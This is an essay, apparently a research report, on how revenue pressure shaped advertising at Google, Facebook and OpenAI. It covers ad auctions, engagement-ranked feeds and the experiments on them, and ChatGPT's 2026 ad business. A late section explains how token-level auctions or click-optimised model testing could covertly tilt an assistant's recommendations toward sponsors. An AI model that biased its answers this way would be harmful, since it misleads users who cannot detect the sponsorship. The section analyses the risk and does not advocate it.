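*Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) pointed out that the auction did not always reward honest bidding. In the earlier case of equal click rates, a click might be worth $1.00 to Pat, with the top position bringing 100 clicks and the second 90. If Pat bids $1.00 and pays 61 cents a click, the gain is $39. If Pat bids 55 cents, the ad drops to second place, but the price falls to 51 cents and the gain rises to $44.10.

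### Zuboff's argument

Every search leaves behind data such as the phrasing of the query, the links the person clicks and the time they spend on a page. In Zuboff's account, Google at first used this data only to improve its service, so the people who supplied it also benefited from it. After the crash, the founders acted as if they were in a "state of exception", a political term for an emergency in which rulers suspend the normal rules. They dropped their opposition to ads and told the seven-person AdWords team to find ways to make more money.

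Google then began using its records to predict which ads people would click. Zuboff calls the data a company collects beyond what its service needs "behavioral surplus". Better predictions earned more money, so Google had a reason to gather as much of this surplus as it could and keep quiet about it. Zuboff argues that the same model later spread to Facebook and then to much of the economy.

The main documentary evidence is a patent application in which three Google scientists described how to build profiles of users for advertising. Zuboff's chapter *The Discovery of Behavioral Surplus* (2018) quotes it at length. A profile could draw on a person's searches, the pages they viewed and the ads they had clicked on. The scientists noted that users sometimes withhold information because of privacy concerns, and proposed to infer what was missing. In one example, an ad for prostate cancer screening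 might go only to people whose profiles contained the attributes "male" and "age 45 and over".

The patent application is good evidence that Google's engineers were thinking about ways to profile people without their help, but much weaker evidence that a financial emergency led them to do so. The European record of the invention, *Generating User Information for Use in Targeted Advertising* (2006), dates the original American filing to December 31, 2003. Google was then finishing its third profitable year and had more than seventeen times as much cash as at the end of 2000.

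A patent application also shows what engineers have thought of, which may differ from what their company does. Google (2003) was still offering advertisers keyword targeting on a page archived in February 2004. Bharat, Lawrence and colleagues (2013) obtained a patent on a related idea, *Serving advertisements using user request information and user information*, only a decade later. Google Patents lists two similar applications, *Results based personalization of advertisements in a search engine* (2005) and *Content-targeted advertising using collected user behavior data* (2005), as abandoned. Companies can use methods they never patent, so none of this proves that Google did not use the ideas.

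Zuboff writes that from late 2000 Google meant to target ads at particular individuals instead of linking them to keywords. More than three years later, advertisers were still choosing and bidding on keywords. Someone who searched for flights to Rome saw travel ads mainly because of the words in the search. In *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, Zuboff makes a more cautious claim, that Google used behavioral data to match ads with keywords, which fits the click auction well. Google made money from records of behavior by using past clicks to rank ads, but this required knowing how often people clicked, not who they were.

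Some of Zuboff's dates and figures are also wrong in ways that make the emergency seem longer or more severe. The same article describes Google in 2001 as one of many start-ups with no revenue, but it had revenue of $86.4 million that year. The book chapter implies that Eric Schmidt, the experienced manager whom investors wanted, arrived in the spring of 2002 and cut budgets amid financial alarm. According to Google's prospectus, Schmidt became chairman in March 2001 and chief executive that July, so any alarm when he arrived came in the year Google first made a profit. Michael Moritz of Sequoia recalled cash leaving the company at a "feral rate", but he was describing its first six or seven months, before the crash.

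### What the crash explains

The crash probably explains how quickly Google came to depend on advertising. It made new investment harder to get, and licensing could not cover the company's costs. Of Google's moves into advertising, the one that best fits this explanation is AdWords, which opened the business to small advertisers in late 2000. But Google was already selling search ads before the crash and would eventually have needed a large source of income, so it might have reached the same business model a few years later without the crash.

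Google's move to charging advertisers by the click in 2002 looks more like a response to a competitor, Overture. Google was already profitable, and Moritz recalled that the founders saw Overture's model, adopted it and improved it. Overture sued Google for patent infringement the same year.

Google adopted more personal ad targeting when it had plenty of money. By 2004 it was testing Gmail, which automatically matched ads to the text of people's email. Google's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* warned investors that bills in California and Massachusetts might interfere. In March 2009, a year after completing its purchase of the advertising company DoubleClick, Google began showing people ads across many websites based on interests it inferred from their browsing. By then it was making billions of dollars a year in profit.

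Other companies were targeting ads by behavior before Google. The trade publication ClickZ remarked that it seemed late for Google to claim the idea, since specialists such as Revenue Science and TACODA had been doing it for several years. Search Engine Journal's *Google Advertising Patents for Behavioral Targeting, Personalization and Profiling* names Yahoo among the companies that already used people's searches to target ads. Competition and the wish to grow explain these later steps better than a shortage of cash does.

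Online tracking also began before the crash. As Zuboff acknowledges, engineers at the browser company Netscape developed the cookie, a small file that lets a website recognize a returning visitor, in 1994. By 1996, during the boom, when internet companies could raise money easily, American regulators and advertisers were arguing over its use to monitor people. In *How Capitalism—Not a Few Bad Actors—Destroyed the Internet*, Matthew Crain (2022) blames surveillance advertising on 25 years of economic policy and gives much less weight to Google's emergency.

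Zuboff's argument is more convincing as a claim about lasting effects. Advertising supplied 77% of Google's revenue in 2001 and 96% in early 2004. Once a company earns nearly all its money from ads, more information about its users is valuable because it makes the ads more effective. A choice made under pressure in 2000 could therefore have shaped what Google did in 2009. The founders had kept control through shares with ten votes each and promised to ignore quarterly targets, yet Google still went on to profile people across the web.

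It is harder to judge whether the bias that Brin and Page feared occurred. Google promised in its prospectus never to accept payment for a place in its search results, and compared its clearly marked ads to those in a newspaper. It seems to have kept ads and search results separate even when money was short. Battelle (2007) reprinted the founders' warning in *For What It's Worth* when Google was rich, partly in response to an "increasing creep in the number of ads" on its results pages.

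### Other survivors

Other companies that survived the crash made money in different ways. Overture let advertisers buy high positions in its search listings, an arrangement Google's founders had rejected. Inktomi, which supplied Microsoft's search engine, charged websites whose pages it indexed. Yahoo stayed a portal, a site that combined search with news, email and other services. It later bought Overture, and in 2003 it earned $238 million on revenue of $1.6 billion, according to Internet News' *Google's Numbers Live Up To Expectations*. Yahoo's profit was more than twice Google's. Amazon kept selling goods and made its first full-year profit in 2003.

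These are only a few cases, and they mostly leave out companies whose choices failed. But each survivor relied on a kind of income that suited its existing business. Amazon's customers were used to paying, while Google had a free service and knew what people were looking for when they might buy it. If AI firms followed the same pattern, a bust would push OpenAI further into advertising to people who use ChatGPT for free, while Anthropic would first seek more revenue from the businesses that already supply most of it.

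## Facebook's search for revenue after its stock market listing

Unlike the young Google, Facebook had plenty of money when investors lost confidence in it. It was already profitable when it sold shares to the public in May 2012, and the sale brought in billions of dollars. Its share price then halved in less than four months, largely because investors doubted that it could make money from people who used it on their phones. Over the next two years, Facebook filled its mobile feeds with ads and let advertisers target people using data from outside the site. The company's accounts support the claim that pressure for revenue led to this growth in advertising fairly well. There is much weaker evidence that the listing led Facebook to favor divisive posts, as critics often claim, because anger keeps people reacting.

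### The listing and the fall in the share price

Facebook made a profit of $1 billion in 2011 and ended the year with $3.9 billion in cash and securities. Its operations brought in about two and a half times as much cash as it spent on property and equipment. Under the announced terms of its listing, Facebook would sell 180 million shares and existing shareholders would sell 241 million (Facebook, 2012). More than half the money therefore went to those shareholders, which suggests that the company did not urgently need cash.

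On May 9, nine days before trading began, Facebook added a warning to its prospectus that growth in mobile use, "where our ability to monetize is unproven", might hurt its revenue. The Facebook app showed fewer ads than the website, so revenue was likely to grow more slowly than the number of users. In the following days, analysts at Morgan Stanley and at least three other banks handling the share sale cut their revenue forecasts, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A key disclosure May 9 2012*.

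Facebook's shares went on sale at $38. On September 4 they fell as low as $17.55, and by then the company had lost more than $50 billion in market value (*Facebook stock slide continues*, 2012). A week later Mark Zuckerberg, the company's founder and chief executive, called the share price disappointing and promised better results as the mobile app became friendlier to advertisers (Stern, Kim and Potter, *Facebook Stock*, 2012).

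Zuckerberg controlled a majority of the votes, so outside shareholders could not replace him. But a falling share price could still put pressure on him, because Facebook paid its staff partly in shares. He conceded that the fall was not helping morale, according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg Admits Disappointment Post-IPO*. Founders who keep control of an AI company would have the same problem if they paid their engineers in shares.

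Facebook (2012) reported a net loss of $157 million for the quarter that included the listing, but the loss came from an accounting rule rather than financial trouble. The rule made the company record $1.3 billion of staff pay in shares, and related taxes, all at once. Without share-based pay and those taxes, it would have had an operating profit of $515 million. It finished the quarter with $10.2 billion in cash and securities.

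### Ads in the mobile feed

Facebook started 2012 with "no ads in our apps at all", as Zuckerberg later put it in Broadcasting & Cable's *Zuckerberg*. The first ads appeared in March, two months before the listing. These "sponsored stories" let a company pay to promote posts about people's interactions with it, such as a friend liking its page. Facebook moved faster after the listing, letting advertisers buy sponsored stories specifically for the mobile feed and, by the autumn, selling ads that prompted people to install other apps.

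On computers, most of Facebook's ads sat in a column to the right of the page, which phones have no room for. Placing ads in the feed, among the posts people were already scrolling through, solved this problem. In its 2012 annual report, reproduced in Facebook's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* (2013), the company said that these ads were more prominent and sold for a higher price than those in the column.

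The table gives mobile's share of Facebook's advertising revenue. Most figures come from the results that Meta, as the company is now called, publishes for investors. Those for the first quarters of 2013 and 2014 come from Fox Business' *Facebook first-quarter revenue up 38 percent* and The Christian Science Monitor's *Facebook earnings triple on surging mobile advertising*.

| Year | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
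|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Almost none | Almost none | 14% | 23% |
| 2013 | 30% | 41% | 49% | 53% |
| 2014 | 59% | 62% | 66% | 69% |

(Facebook gave no separate figures for early 2012, but a share of 11% for the whole year leaves almost nothing for the first half.)

Facebook's mobile advertising revenue grew from about $150 million in the third quarter of 2012 to about $2.5 billion in the last quarter of 2014. Revenue from advertising on computers grew only from about $940 million to $1.1 billion, so mobile accounted for more than nine-tenths of the growth. The share price also recovered, passing $60 in the spring of 2014.

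In the third quarter of 2012, when its share price was at its lowest, Facebook also introduced two ways to target ads with data from outside the site. According to WikiRate's *Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Annual Form 10-K report 2012*, Custom Audiences let marketers find their offline customers among Facebook's users. A shop could match its customer list against Facebook accounts and show ads to those people. Facebook Exchange was an auction in which advertisers bid in real time to show an ad to a particular visitor, typically someone who had looked at their products on another website. The timing suggests that investors' doubts played a part, but another plausible explanation is competition from Google, which had been selling ads based on people's browsing across the web since 2009.

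Facebook also changed how its staff worked. Zuckerberg said when announcing the third-quarter results that "we are deeply integrating monetization into our product teams" (Facebook, 2012). OpenAI similarly told its staff in December 2026 to consider a project's effect on revenue before pursuing it. Neither company gave up other aims entirely. Two years after the listing, Facebook was still warning investors that it put user growth, engagement and the user experience ahead of short-term financial results (Facebook, 2014).

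Those aims can conflict, however. Facebook explained in its 2012 report that more engagement, or how much people use a product, generally creates more opportunities to show ads. A person who scrolls past 60 posts instead of 30 passes roughly twice as many places for an ad. The company therefore has a financial interest in how it orders the posts.

### How an engagement-ranked feed works

A social network usually has far more posts available for each person than that person will read. An engagement-ranked feed chooses among them by predicting how the person will react. In outline, the process has four steps:

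1. The system collects candidate posts, for example from the person's friends and groups.
2. It uses past behavior to estimate the chance that the person will react to each post in various ways, such as liking it or writing a comment.
3. It multiplies each chance by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results.
4. It puts the posts with the highest totals at the top.

If *p* is the chance of a particular reaction and *w* is its weight, the score of a post is

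score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + …

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of user reaction, including lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

The weights Facebook gives to different interactions reflect a choice about what behavior to encourage. In January 2018 it announced that it would favor "meaningful social interactions", meaning exchanges between people rather than passive reading and watching. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, based on leaked documents, that under the new system a like counted for 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text for 5, and a substantial comment for 30. The system also adjusted these points for how the people involved were connected.

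Suppose Facebook has to choose between a useful post that explains how to claim a tax refund and a divisive one that insults supporters of a political party. The table uses invented numbers to show the reactions the system predicts if 1,000 people see each post.

| Reaction | Points each | Useful post: reactions | Useful post: points | Divisive post: reactions | Divisive post: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
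| Like | 1 | 200 | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 20 | 100 | 30 | 150 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 20 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Substantial comment | 30 | 5 | 150 | 40 | 1,200 |
| **Total** | | | **550** | | **1,500** |

The useful post gets four times as many likes and more reactions in total, but the divisive post scores almost three times as high because people argue in the comments. In this example, the divisive post would score higher at any comment weight above about 3. The formula counts angry and kind replies equally unless the company adds a way to distinguish them. The same weights would also raise the scores of posts about a birth or a bereavement, which friends answer with long comments. Facebook could therefore have chosen these weights in good faith and still have rewarded quarrels.

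### Experiments on ranked feeds

Milli and colleagues tested how engagement ranking affects a real feed. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. The users then rated both sets of tweets in mixed order.

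The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much tweets normally vary). If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average ranked tweet was angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. After reading them, people felt worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own side, by 0.08.

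The users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm had picked, although Twitter's own experiments had found that ranking kept people on the site longer. This is probably the most important result for a company under revenue pressure, because it suggests time spent can rise without people getting more of what they say they want. Developers face a similar problem when they use engagement to train chatbots. The researchers also built a feed from the tweets each person said they wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more posts that agreed with the reader's existing views.

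The Twitter study measured what people saw and how they felt immediately afterwards. The largest collaboration with a platform tested whether ranking changes people's politics. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds instead of ranked ones. In other experiments they removed reshared posts, showed fewer posts from politically like-minded sources, or removed political ads. According to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), none of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization or other political attitudes.

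These null results deserve a lot of weight because the experiments took place on the real platforms during a bitter election, when a harmful effect should have been easiest to find. The changes were also large enough to matter. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) cites the same research as evidence that ranking and resharing strongly shaped which political content people saw and engaged with. A later study by Gauthier and others switched users between ranked and chronological feeds. It had mixed results for political opinions but found no change in how people felt about the opposing party.

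However, all these experiments changed the feeds of individuals and left the rest of the network alone. A person with a chronological feed still has friends who see ranked ones, and still reads posts by people who have learned what the ranking rewards. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions form and spread, points out that changing a feed changes how people interact with one another. An effect on a whole society could therefore be larger than an experiment on individuals can detect. This makes the size of any such effect uncertain, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

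Researchers have had more success changing the ranking than switching it off. Piccardi and others used a browser extension to move hostile political posts lower in people's feeds on X (formerly Twitter) for ten days. They measured polarization as the gap between people's ratings of the two parties on a scale of 0 to 100, and found that the gap narrowed by 2.1 points.

Stray and colleagues ran a longer test on Facebook, Reddit and X. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to keep their normal feeds or to use one of five alternatives, from September 2024 to February 2025. The first alternative ranked posts higher if they showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion. The second did the same and also ranked insulting or outraged posts lower. The third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans. The fourth replaced them with posts likely to interest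 supporters of both parties, and the fifth added news from credible sources.

On average, the alternatives reduced polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between the ratings of the two parties shrank by about 1.5 points. That is a very small change for one person, but it would offset two and a half years of the gap's growth in recent decades, which has been about 0.6 points a year. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for political opponents, support for partisan violence, or beliefs about how many others support it.

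Three of the ten outcomes the researchers chose in advance showed statistically significant effects. If the new feeds had done nothing and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 40% chance of at least one such result, but only about a 1% chance of three. So the feeds probably did something, though it is less certain that all three effects are real. The extension worked only on computers, which would tend to weaken any effect. Sixty-two percent of the participants leaned toward the Democrats.

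The effects on use are more relevant to revenue. People spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Companies have some reason to worry about removing hostility, since an earlier field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and others found that toxic posts increase engagement. But if the drop in use is this small, a company under pressure to grow could make its feed less hostile without sacrificing its ad business. The danger may come less from deliberate choices than from teams that keep whatever raises engagement without checking what else it does. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization* describes such side effects in a controlled experiment, where personalizing a ranking while rewarding engagement divided the audience further and led people to consume more extreme material.

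### How much the listing explains

Facebook would have needed mobile ads even if it had stayed private, but pressure to show growth after its disappointing listing probably made it move into them faster. It had put its first ads in the mobile feed before it listed. By the end of 2012, 680 million of its 1.06 billion monthly users were on phones, including 157 million who used only phones, and use on computers was declining in the United States and other important markets. After the listing, Zuckerberg promised progress on mobile ads while answering questions about the share price, and mobile's share of ad revenue rose from 14% to 23% in the following quarter.

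Feed ranking is much harder to blame on the listing. Facebook was ranking posts years before it sold shares to the public, and advertising already supplied 85% of its revenue in 2011. The 2018 change came almost six years after the listing, when the company was financially strong. Facebook had $38.3 billion in cash and securities in September 2017, and in the first quarter of 2018 it made a net profit of $5.0 billion, according to Meta. Zuckerberg also told users to expect the change to reduce the time they spent on the site, which a company desperate for ad revenue is unlikely to have chosen.

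The change could still have served Facebook's commercial interests in the long run. A social network depends on its users to supply most of its material for free, and if they stop posting and replying, their friends eventually have less reason to visit. Facebook might sensibly have given up some viewing time to keep people interacting and protect its future growth, a motive a company can have in any financial climate.

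Facebook was never short of cash in this period, so we cannot learn from this case how a company behaves when money is scarce. In 2012 it increased its staff by 44%, rebuilt its apps and developed several kinds of advertising at the same time. Its cash also let it show fewer ads on phones than on computers while it worked out what users would tolerate. A firm with a few months' money left might have crowded the feed with ads immediately, or sold itself to a richer company. Facebook's investors also wanted growth, whereas investors after a bust might prefer a smaller company that makes a profit.

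In December 2026, OpenAI resembled Facebook in 2012 more than it resembled a firm running out of money. It had large reserves, a planned listing and investors who doubted its growth. If Facebook is a guide, such a firm may push advertising harder even without a bust. The comparison is imperfect because Facebook was already profitable and had been selling ads for years, while OpenAI was still losing money and had been selling them for less than a year.

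## Advertising inside AI assistants

OpenAI put its first ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. At Harvard in October 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that ads "fundamentally misalign a user's incentives" with those of the company providing the service, and called them a "last resort", according to Tubefilter (2026). At the time, OpenAI planned for people who could afford ChatGPT to pay for those who could not. Much of the misalignment Altman described comes from what a company gains or loses when a user sends one more message.

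### What an extra message is worth

Every message costs the developer some computing. A subscriber on a fixed monthly price pays nothing extra for an additional message, so the developer loses a little money on it. If the service carries ads, the developer can make money on it instead. Let *P* be the monthly price, *n* the number of messages, *c* the average computing cost of a message and *a* the average ad revenue from one. The monthly profit from a user is then

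profit = *P* + (*a* − *c*) × *n*

Without ads, *a* is zero and each extra message lowers profit by *c*. With ads, an extra message raises profit if *a* is greater than *c*. If advertisers pay by the view, *a* is the share of messages that carry an ad multiplied by the price per view.

The table uses invented figures. A message costs half a cent, and advertisers pay $25 per 1,000 views, or 2.5 cents a view.

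| Plan | Profit at 300 messages a month | Profit at 600 messages a month | Effect of one more message |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 subscription, no ads | $18.50 | $17.00 | –0.5 cents |
| Free, no ads | –$1.50 | –$3.00 | –0.5 cents |
| Free, ad with one message in ten | –$0.75 | –$1.50 | –0.25 cents |
| Free, ad with every second message | $2.25 | $4.50 | +0.75 cents |

The developer breaks even on free users' messages when one in five carries an ad. With fewer ads, it would still prefer those users to send fewer messages, so a few ads do not automatically give a company a reason to prolong conversations. Showing more ads, charging more for them or cutting computing costs can make longer conversations profitable.

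The formula leaves out some of the value of frequent use. People who rarely open an app tend to cancel their subscriptions, so a company without ads also wants customers to use its app regularly. But once a subscriber is sure to renew, further messages only add to the company's costs. With ads, further use keeps bringing in revenue until advertisers exhaust their budgets or users lose patience.

If advertisers pay only for clicks, *a* depends on the chance that the person clicks, and an extra hour of aimless chat may earn the company nothing. The company therefore has less reason to prolong every conversation and more reason to steer conversations toward shopping.

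### How ChatGPT's ads work

OpenAI announced its plans in January 2026. Ads would appear on the free version and on Go, a plan costing $8 a month, but not on the more expensive plans. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out five principles:

- Advertising supports the company's mission by making AI more accessible.
- Ads do not influence answers, and are always labeled and separate from them.
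- Advertisers cannot see conversations, and OpenAI never sells them users' data.
- Users can turn off personalization, and can always choose a way to avoid ads.
- OpenAI does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, and puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

The test began in the United States on February 9. OpenAI matched ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past responses to ads, according to *Pagsubok ng mga ad sa ChatGPT* (2026), the Filipino edition of its launch announcement. Someone looking up recipes might see an ad for grocery delivery below the answer. People on the free plan could opt out of ads in exchange for fewer messages a day. This offer fits the formula, since a message without an ad brings in no revenue to offset its cost.

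Advertisers at first paid by the view. According to PPC Land, the price fell from $60 per 1,000 views to as little as $25 in nine weeks, while OpenAI cut its minimum ad spend from $250,000 to $50,000. At $25, a company must show 2.4 times as many ads to earn the same revenue as at $60. A bust would probably lower prices too, because businesses short of money tend to spend less on advertising. An ad-funded developer would then have to show more ads to maintain its revenue.

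In May OpenAI let businesses buy ads through a self-service system and pay by the click. It also gave them tools to track whether people went on to buy something, one of advertisers' most frequent requests according to OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026). OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, suggests a starting bid of $3 to $5 a click. An auction weighs each bid by the ad's relevance, much as Google's click auction did. Unlike Google's early advertisers, who chose exact keywords, ChatGPT's advertisers can only suggest topics, and OpenAI's system infers from the conversation what the person wants.

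The annualized run rate of OpenAI's ad business was $100 million in March, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*, and $1 billion by the end of August. By then most campaigns paid for clicks or aimed at outcomes such as purchases, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Sarah Friar, the finance chief, said in early December that the run rate had been $2 billion before the holidays and had reached $3 billion after a spike on Cyber Monday, November 30. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) notes that the higher figure may reflect a seasonal peak.

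These run rates are far higher than total ad revenue for 2026 will be. If the run rate rose steadily between the reported dates and stayed at $3 billion throughout December, ads would earn about $0.9 billion for the year. OpenAI had projected $2.5 billion for 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to daily.dev.

Revenue per user is also still small. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, Constantin reports, so even a $3 billion pace comes to about $2.50 per user a year, or 0.7 cents a day. This average includes subscribers and people in countries without ads. At the hypothetical cost of half a cent a message, that would not pay for two messages a day. An average extra message may therefore not yet make money for OpenAI, though extra messages in some conversations about shopping probably do. To reach $100 billion a year, OpenAI would have to multiply its December pace by 33, which it could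 not do by adding users alone.

### What has changed since January

OpenAI's promise not to optimize for time spent has become less prominent, though it is the promise that bears most directly on the value of an extra message. In January it opened the principle headed "long-term value". The February announcement kept that heading, but the text below it described how ads could help people discover products and omitted the pledges not to optimize for time and to put trust ahead of revenue. The May announcement restated only three principles, covering independent answers, private conversations and user control. In August OpenAI again cited its ads principles without repeating the pledge about time. OpenAI has not announced that it withdrew the pledge, and its omission from product announcements is weak evidence of a change in policy.

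In August OpenAI also wrote that protecting people's trust in ChatGPT "remains our North Star". In December, Brockman used the same phrase for revenue in the memo to staff. The January principles put user trust above revenue, and a product team probably could not treat both as the most important thing.

Other changes are easier to document:

- **Labels.** In June, OpenAI replaced the word "Sponsored" with "Ad" and moved it from the top left of the box to the right side of the ad, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Drops Sponsored Label For Ad Label* (2026). The new word is plainer, but the new position may be easier to miss.
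- **Data.** The privacy policy of April 30 disclosed that OpenAI receives purchase data from advertisers and shares identifiers, such as those in cookies, with marketing partners, The Keyword reports. That is different from selling conversations, so it does not break the January promise, though many users would probably not expect it.
- **Controls.** In June the company removed a description of ad personalization settings from its privacy policy, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. OpenAI still said in August that users could control personalization.
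- **Sensitive topics.** In January OpenAI planned to keep ads away from topics such as health during the test. By November 20, OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) excluded conversations about a sensitive health condition of the user or someone close to them, which appears to leave room for ads in more general discussions of health. Approved American advertisers could also promote health insurance, dental services, credit cards and personal loans.

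The November policy also contains a strong safeguard, a ban on ads in conversations that show unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, loneliness, grief or serious financial hardship. If OpenAI's systems recognize these conversations reliably, prolonging them costs the company money and brings in no ad revenue. The ban is a weaker safeguard against encouraging habitual use, because someone who turns to ChatGPT every night for comfort may also ask it for shopping advice in other conversations, where ads can appear.

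### Who gains when ads pay for free service

Ads can also benefit users by paying for a service they would not otherwise get. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, built a mathematical model of this trade-off. One company offers several plans and chooses the quality, the amount of advertising and the price of each. Users differ in how much they value quality, and each picks the plan that suits them best or goes without. A user's benefit from a plan is

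benefit = *θ* × *q* × (1 − *δα*) − price

Here *θ*, between 0 and 1, is how much the user values quality, *q* is the quality the company supplies, and *α* is the amount of advertising, from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum). *δ* is the fraction of quality lost at maximum advertising, for instance because users trust the answers less or hold back personal details. Higher quality costs the company more, but it also makes ads more valuable, since a better assistant learns more about what the user wants.

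If the company can sell only subscriptions, the half of users who value quality least get nothing useful. They would pay something for a cheap plan, but if that plan were good, some customers on expensive plans would switch to it, and the company would lose more from them than it gained from the new customers. Advertising gives the company more reason to offer a good cheap or free plan, because it can then earn money from people who pay little or nothing.

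Ji and colleagues illustrate the effects with an example in which the maximum amount of advertising lowers quality by 60%. Applying their formulas to this example gives the following groups.

| Users, ranked by how much they value quality | What they get once the company sells ads | Compared with subscriptions only |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom 25% | Ads and no useful service | No change |
| Next 42% | Maximum ads and a more capable assistant | Better off |
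| Next 18% | Some ads and a less capable assistant | Worse off |
| Top 15% | The same ad-free service at a higher price | Worse off |

Users in the top group are worse off even though they see no ads. The plans just below theirs have become worse, so they have less reason to switch, and the company can charge them more. By the same formulas, the user who values quality most pays 5% more for the same service.

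A limit on advertising can leave users better off overall than either a ban or no limit. In another example, the maximum amount of advertising destroys 90% of quality. The total benefit to users, in the model's units, is 0.042 if a law bans ads, 0.032 if there is no limit, and 0.049 if a law caps advertising at 78% of the maximum. Under a ban, the company stops serving the bottom half of users. Without a limit, ads make the cheaper plans so bad that these plans offer their users little and put little pressure on the price of the better ones. The cap leaves enough ad revenue to pay for the cheaper plans while keeping them good enough to compete with the expensive ones.

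In the model, a ban can hurt the people it leaves without a service, and a regulator who wants to help users should expect the company to respond by redesigning every plan. A cap of 78% would not necessarily suit ChatGPT, because the result depends on numbers that nobody has measured. A slightly tighter limit also hurts users in the model whenever some of them already get no useful service.

The main model leaves out competition and manipulation. Competition would limit how much a company could charge, because subscribers could switch to a rival. Biased recommendations count as lower quality in the model, but users know how much lower when they choose a plan, so nobody unknowingly buys the wrong product. Users also do not decide how many messages to send, so the model cannot be used to predict whether an ad-funded assistant would try to hold their attention.

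The model also includes no investors willing to fund losses, so it describes a company after a bust quite well. For years, investors' money helped OpenAI offer a capable free service without ads. Without that money, the realistic alternative to ads might be a much worse free service or none. Ji and colleagues add that a company with high fixed costs might not survive on subscriptions, in which case their comparison would no longer apply.

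### Putting ads in the answer

Users can easily tell an ad below an answer from the answer itself. But sponsorship could also affect the answer, by changing which products an assistant mentions, their order and how warmly it describes them. PPC Land reports concerns in December 2025 that OpenAI's models might favor sponsored content in their responses, although OpenAI's principle of independent answers forbids such favoritism.

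Researchers have already worked out ways to sell such influence. Ji and colleagues cite Dütting and others, who designed auctions that operate on tokens, the words or parts of words from which a language model builds its text. A model normally gives each possible next token a probability and picks one. In an auction, advertisers could pay to shift those probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant asked about running shoes would name brand A first 55% of the time and brand B 45%. If B buys one-fifth of the influence over that choice, the chance that B comes first rises to

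0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 100% = 56%

After the payment, the assistant is more likely to recommend brand B than brand A. Nobody could detect this from a single answer, because both brands were already plausible recommendations. To detect the change, an outsider would have to ask the same question hundreds of times and know what the model would have written without the payment.

A company could also let advertising affect its assistant's answers without any advertiser paying for a particular answer. It might test two versions of a model and keep the one that leads to more clicks on the ads below the answers. The need for ad revenue would then have shaped all the answers. Whether this would break OpenAI's promise depends on how broadly the company reads it. The January wording, that OpenAI optimizes answers for what is "most helpful to you", seems to rule out this practice.

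Other research concerns when to show an ad. Alaei and others studied how long to wait as a conversation reveals what a person wants, and Zhang and others weighed the revenue from an ad now against the risk that the user leaves or never subscribes. Scarce capital would affect the second choice by raising the rate at which a company discounts future revenue. Suppose that heavier advertising would earn an extra $3 per user this year but cost 40 cents in every later year, as some users drift away. At a discount rate of 10%, the later losses are worth $4 today, which is more than the ads would earn. At 20% they are worth $2, so the company would gain by showing the ads.

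Experiments suggest that labeling ads doesn't fully protect users. According to Ji and colleagues, Tang and others found that people can fail to recognize sponsored recommendations in a chatbot's answers even when the chatbot discloses them. Qin and others found that disclosure can reduce trust in the assistant by making it seem less neutral, even if the ad is for a product the person was looking for. An ad-funded company therefore risks losing trust if it labels ads clearly, and leaving people unaware that they are reading an ad if it doesn't.

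Evidence on how users respond to ads is mixed. Zappi, a market research company, surveyed 1,000 American users of AI assistants, and 27% said ads would make them less willing to use personalization. OpenAI reported in March that ads had no effect on its measures of trust and that users rarely dismissed the ads, but it gave no figures. Its ads also appear below answers, where they are much easier to recognize than the recommendations Tang and others studied.

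There is less evidence on whether the ads sway people. OpenAI reports that one online retailer earned three times what it spent on ChatGPT ads over 28 days. Some of its customers might have bought without the ads, and companies tend to publicize their successes. An experiment that randomly withheld ads from some users and compared their purchases with those of other users would give much better evidence.

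### Wider access and weaker promises

OpenAI's main argument for ads is that they fund access for people who cannot pay. Friar told an audience at Davos in January that the company's mission was to benefit humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026). This is a serious argument because most ChatGPT users do not subscribe. The model of Ji and colleagues supports part of it. Altman said that Instagram had given him a more favorable view of ads because its ads "added value" to him, The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* reports.

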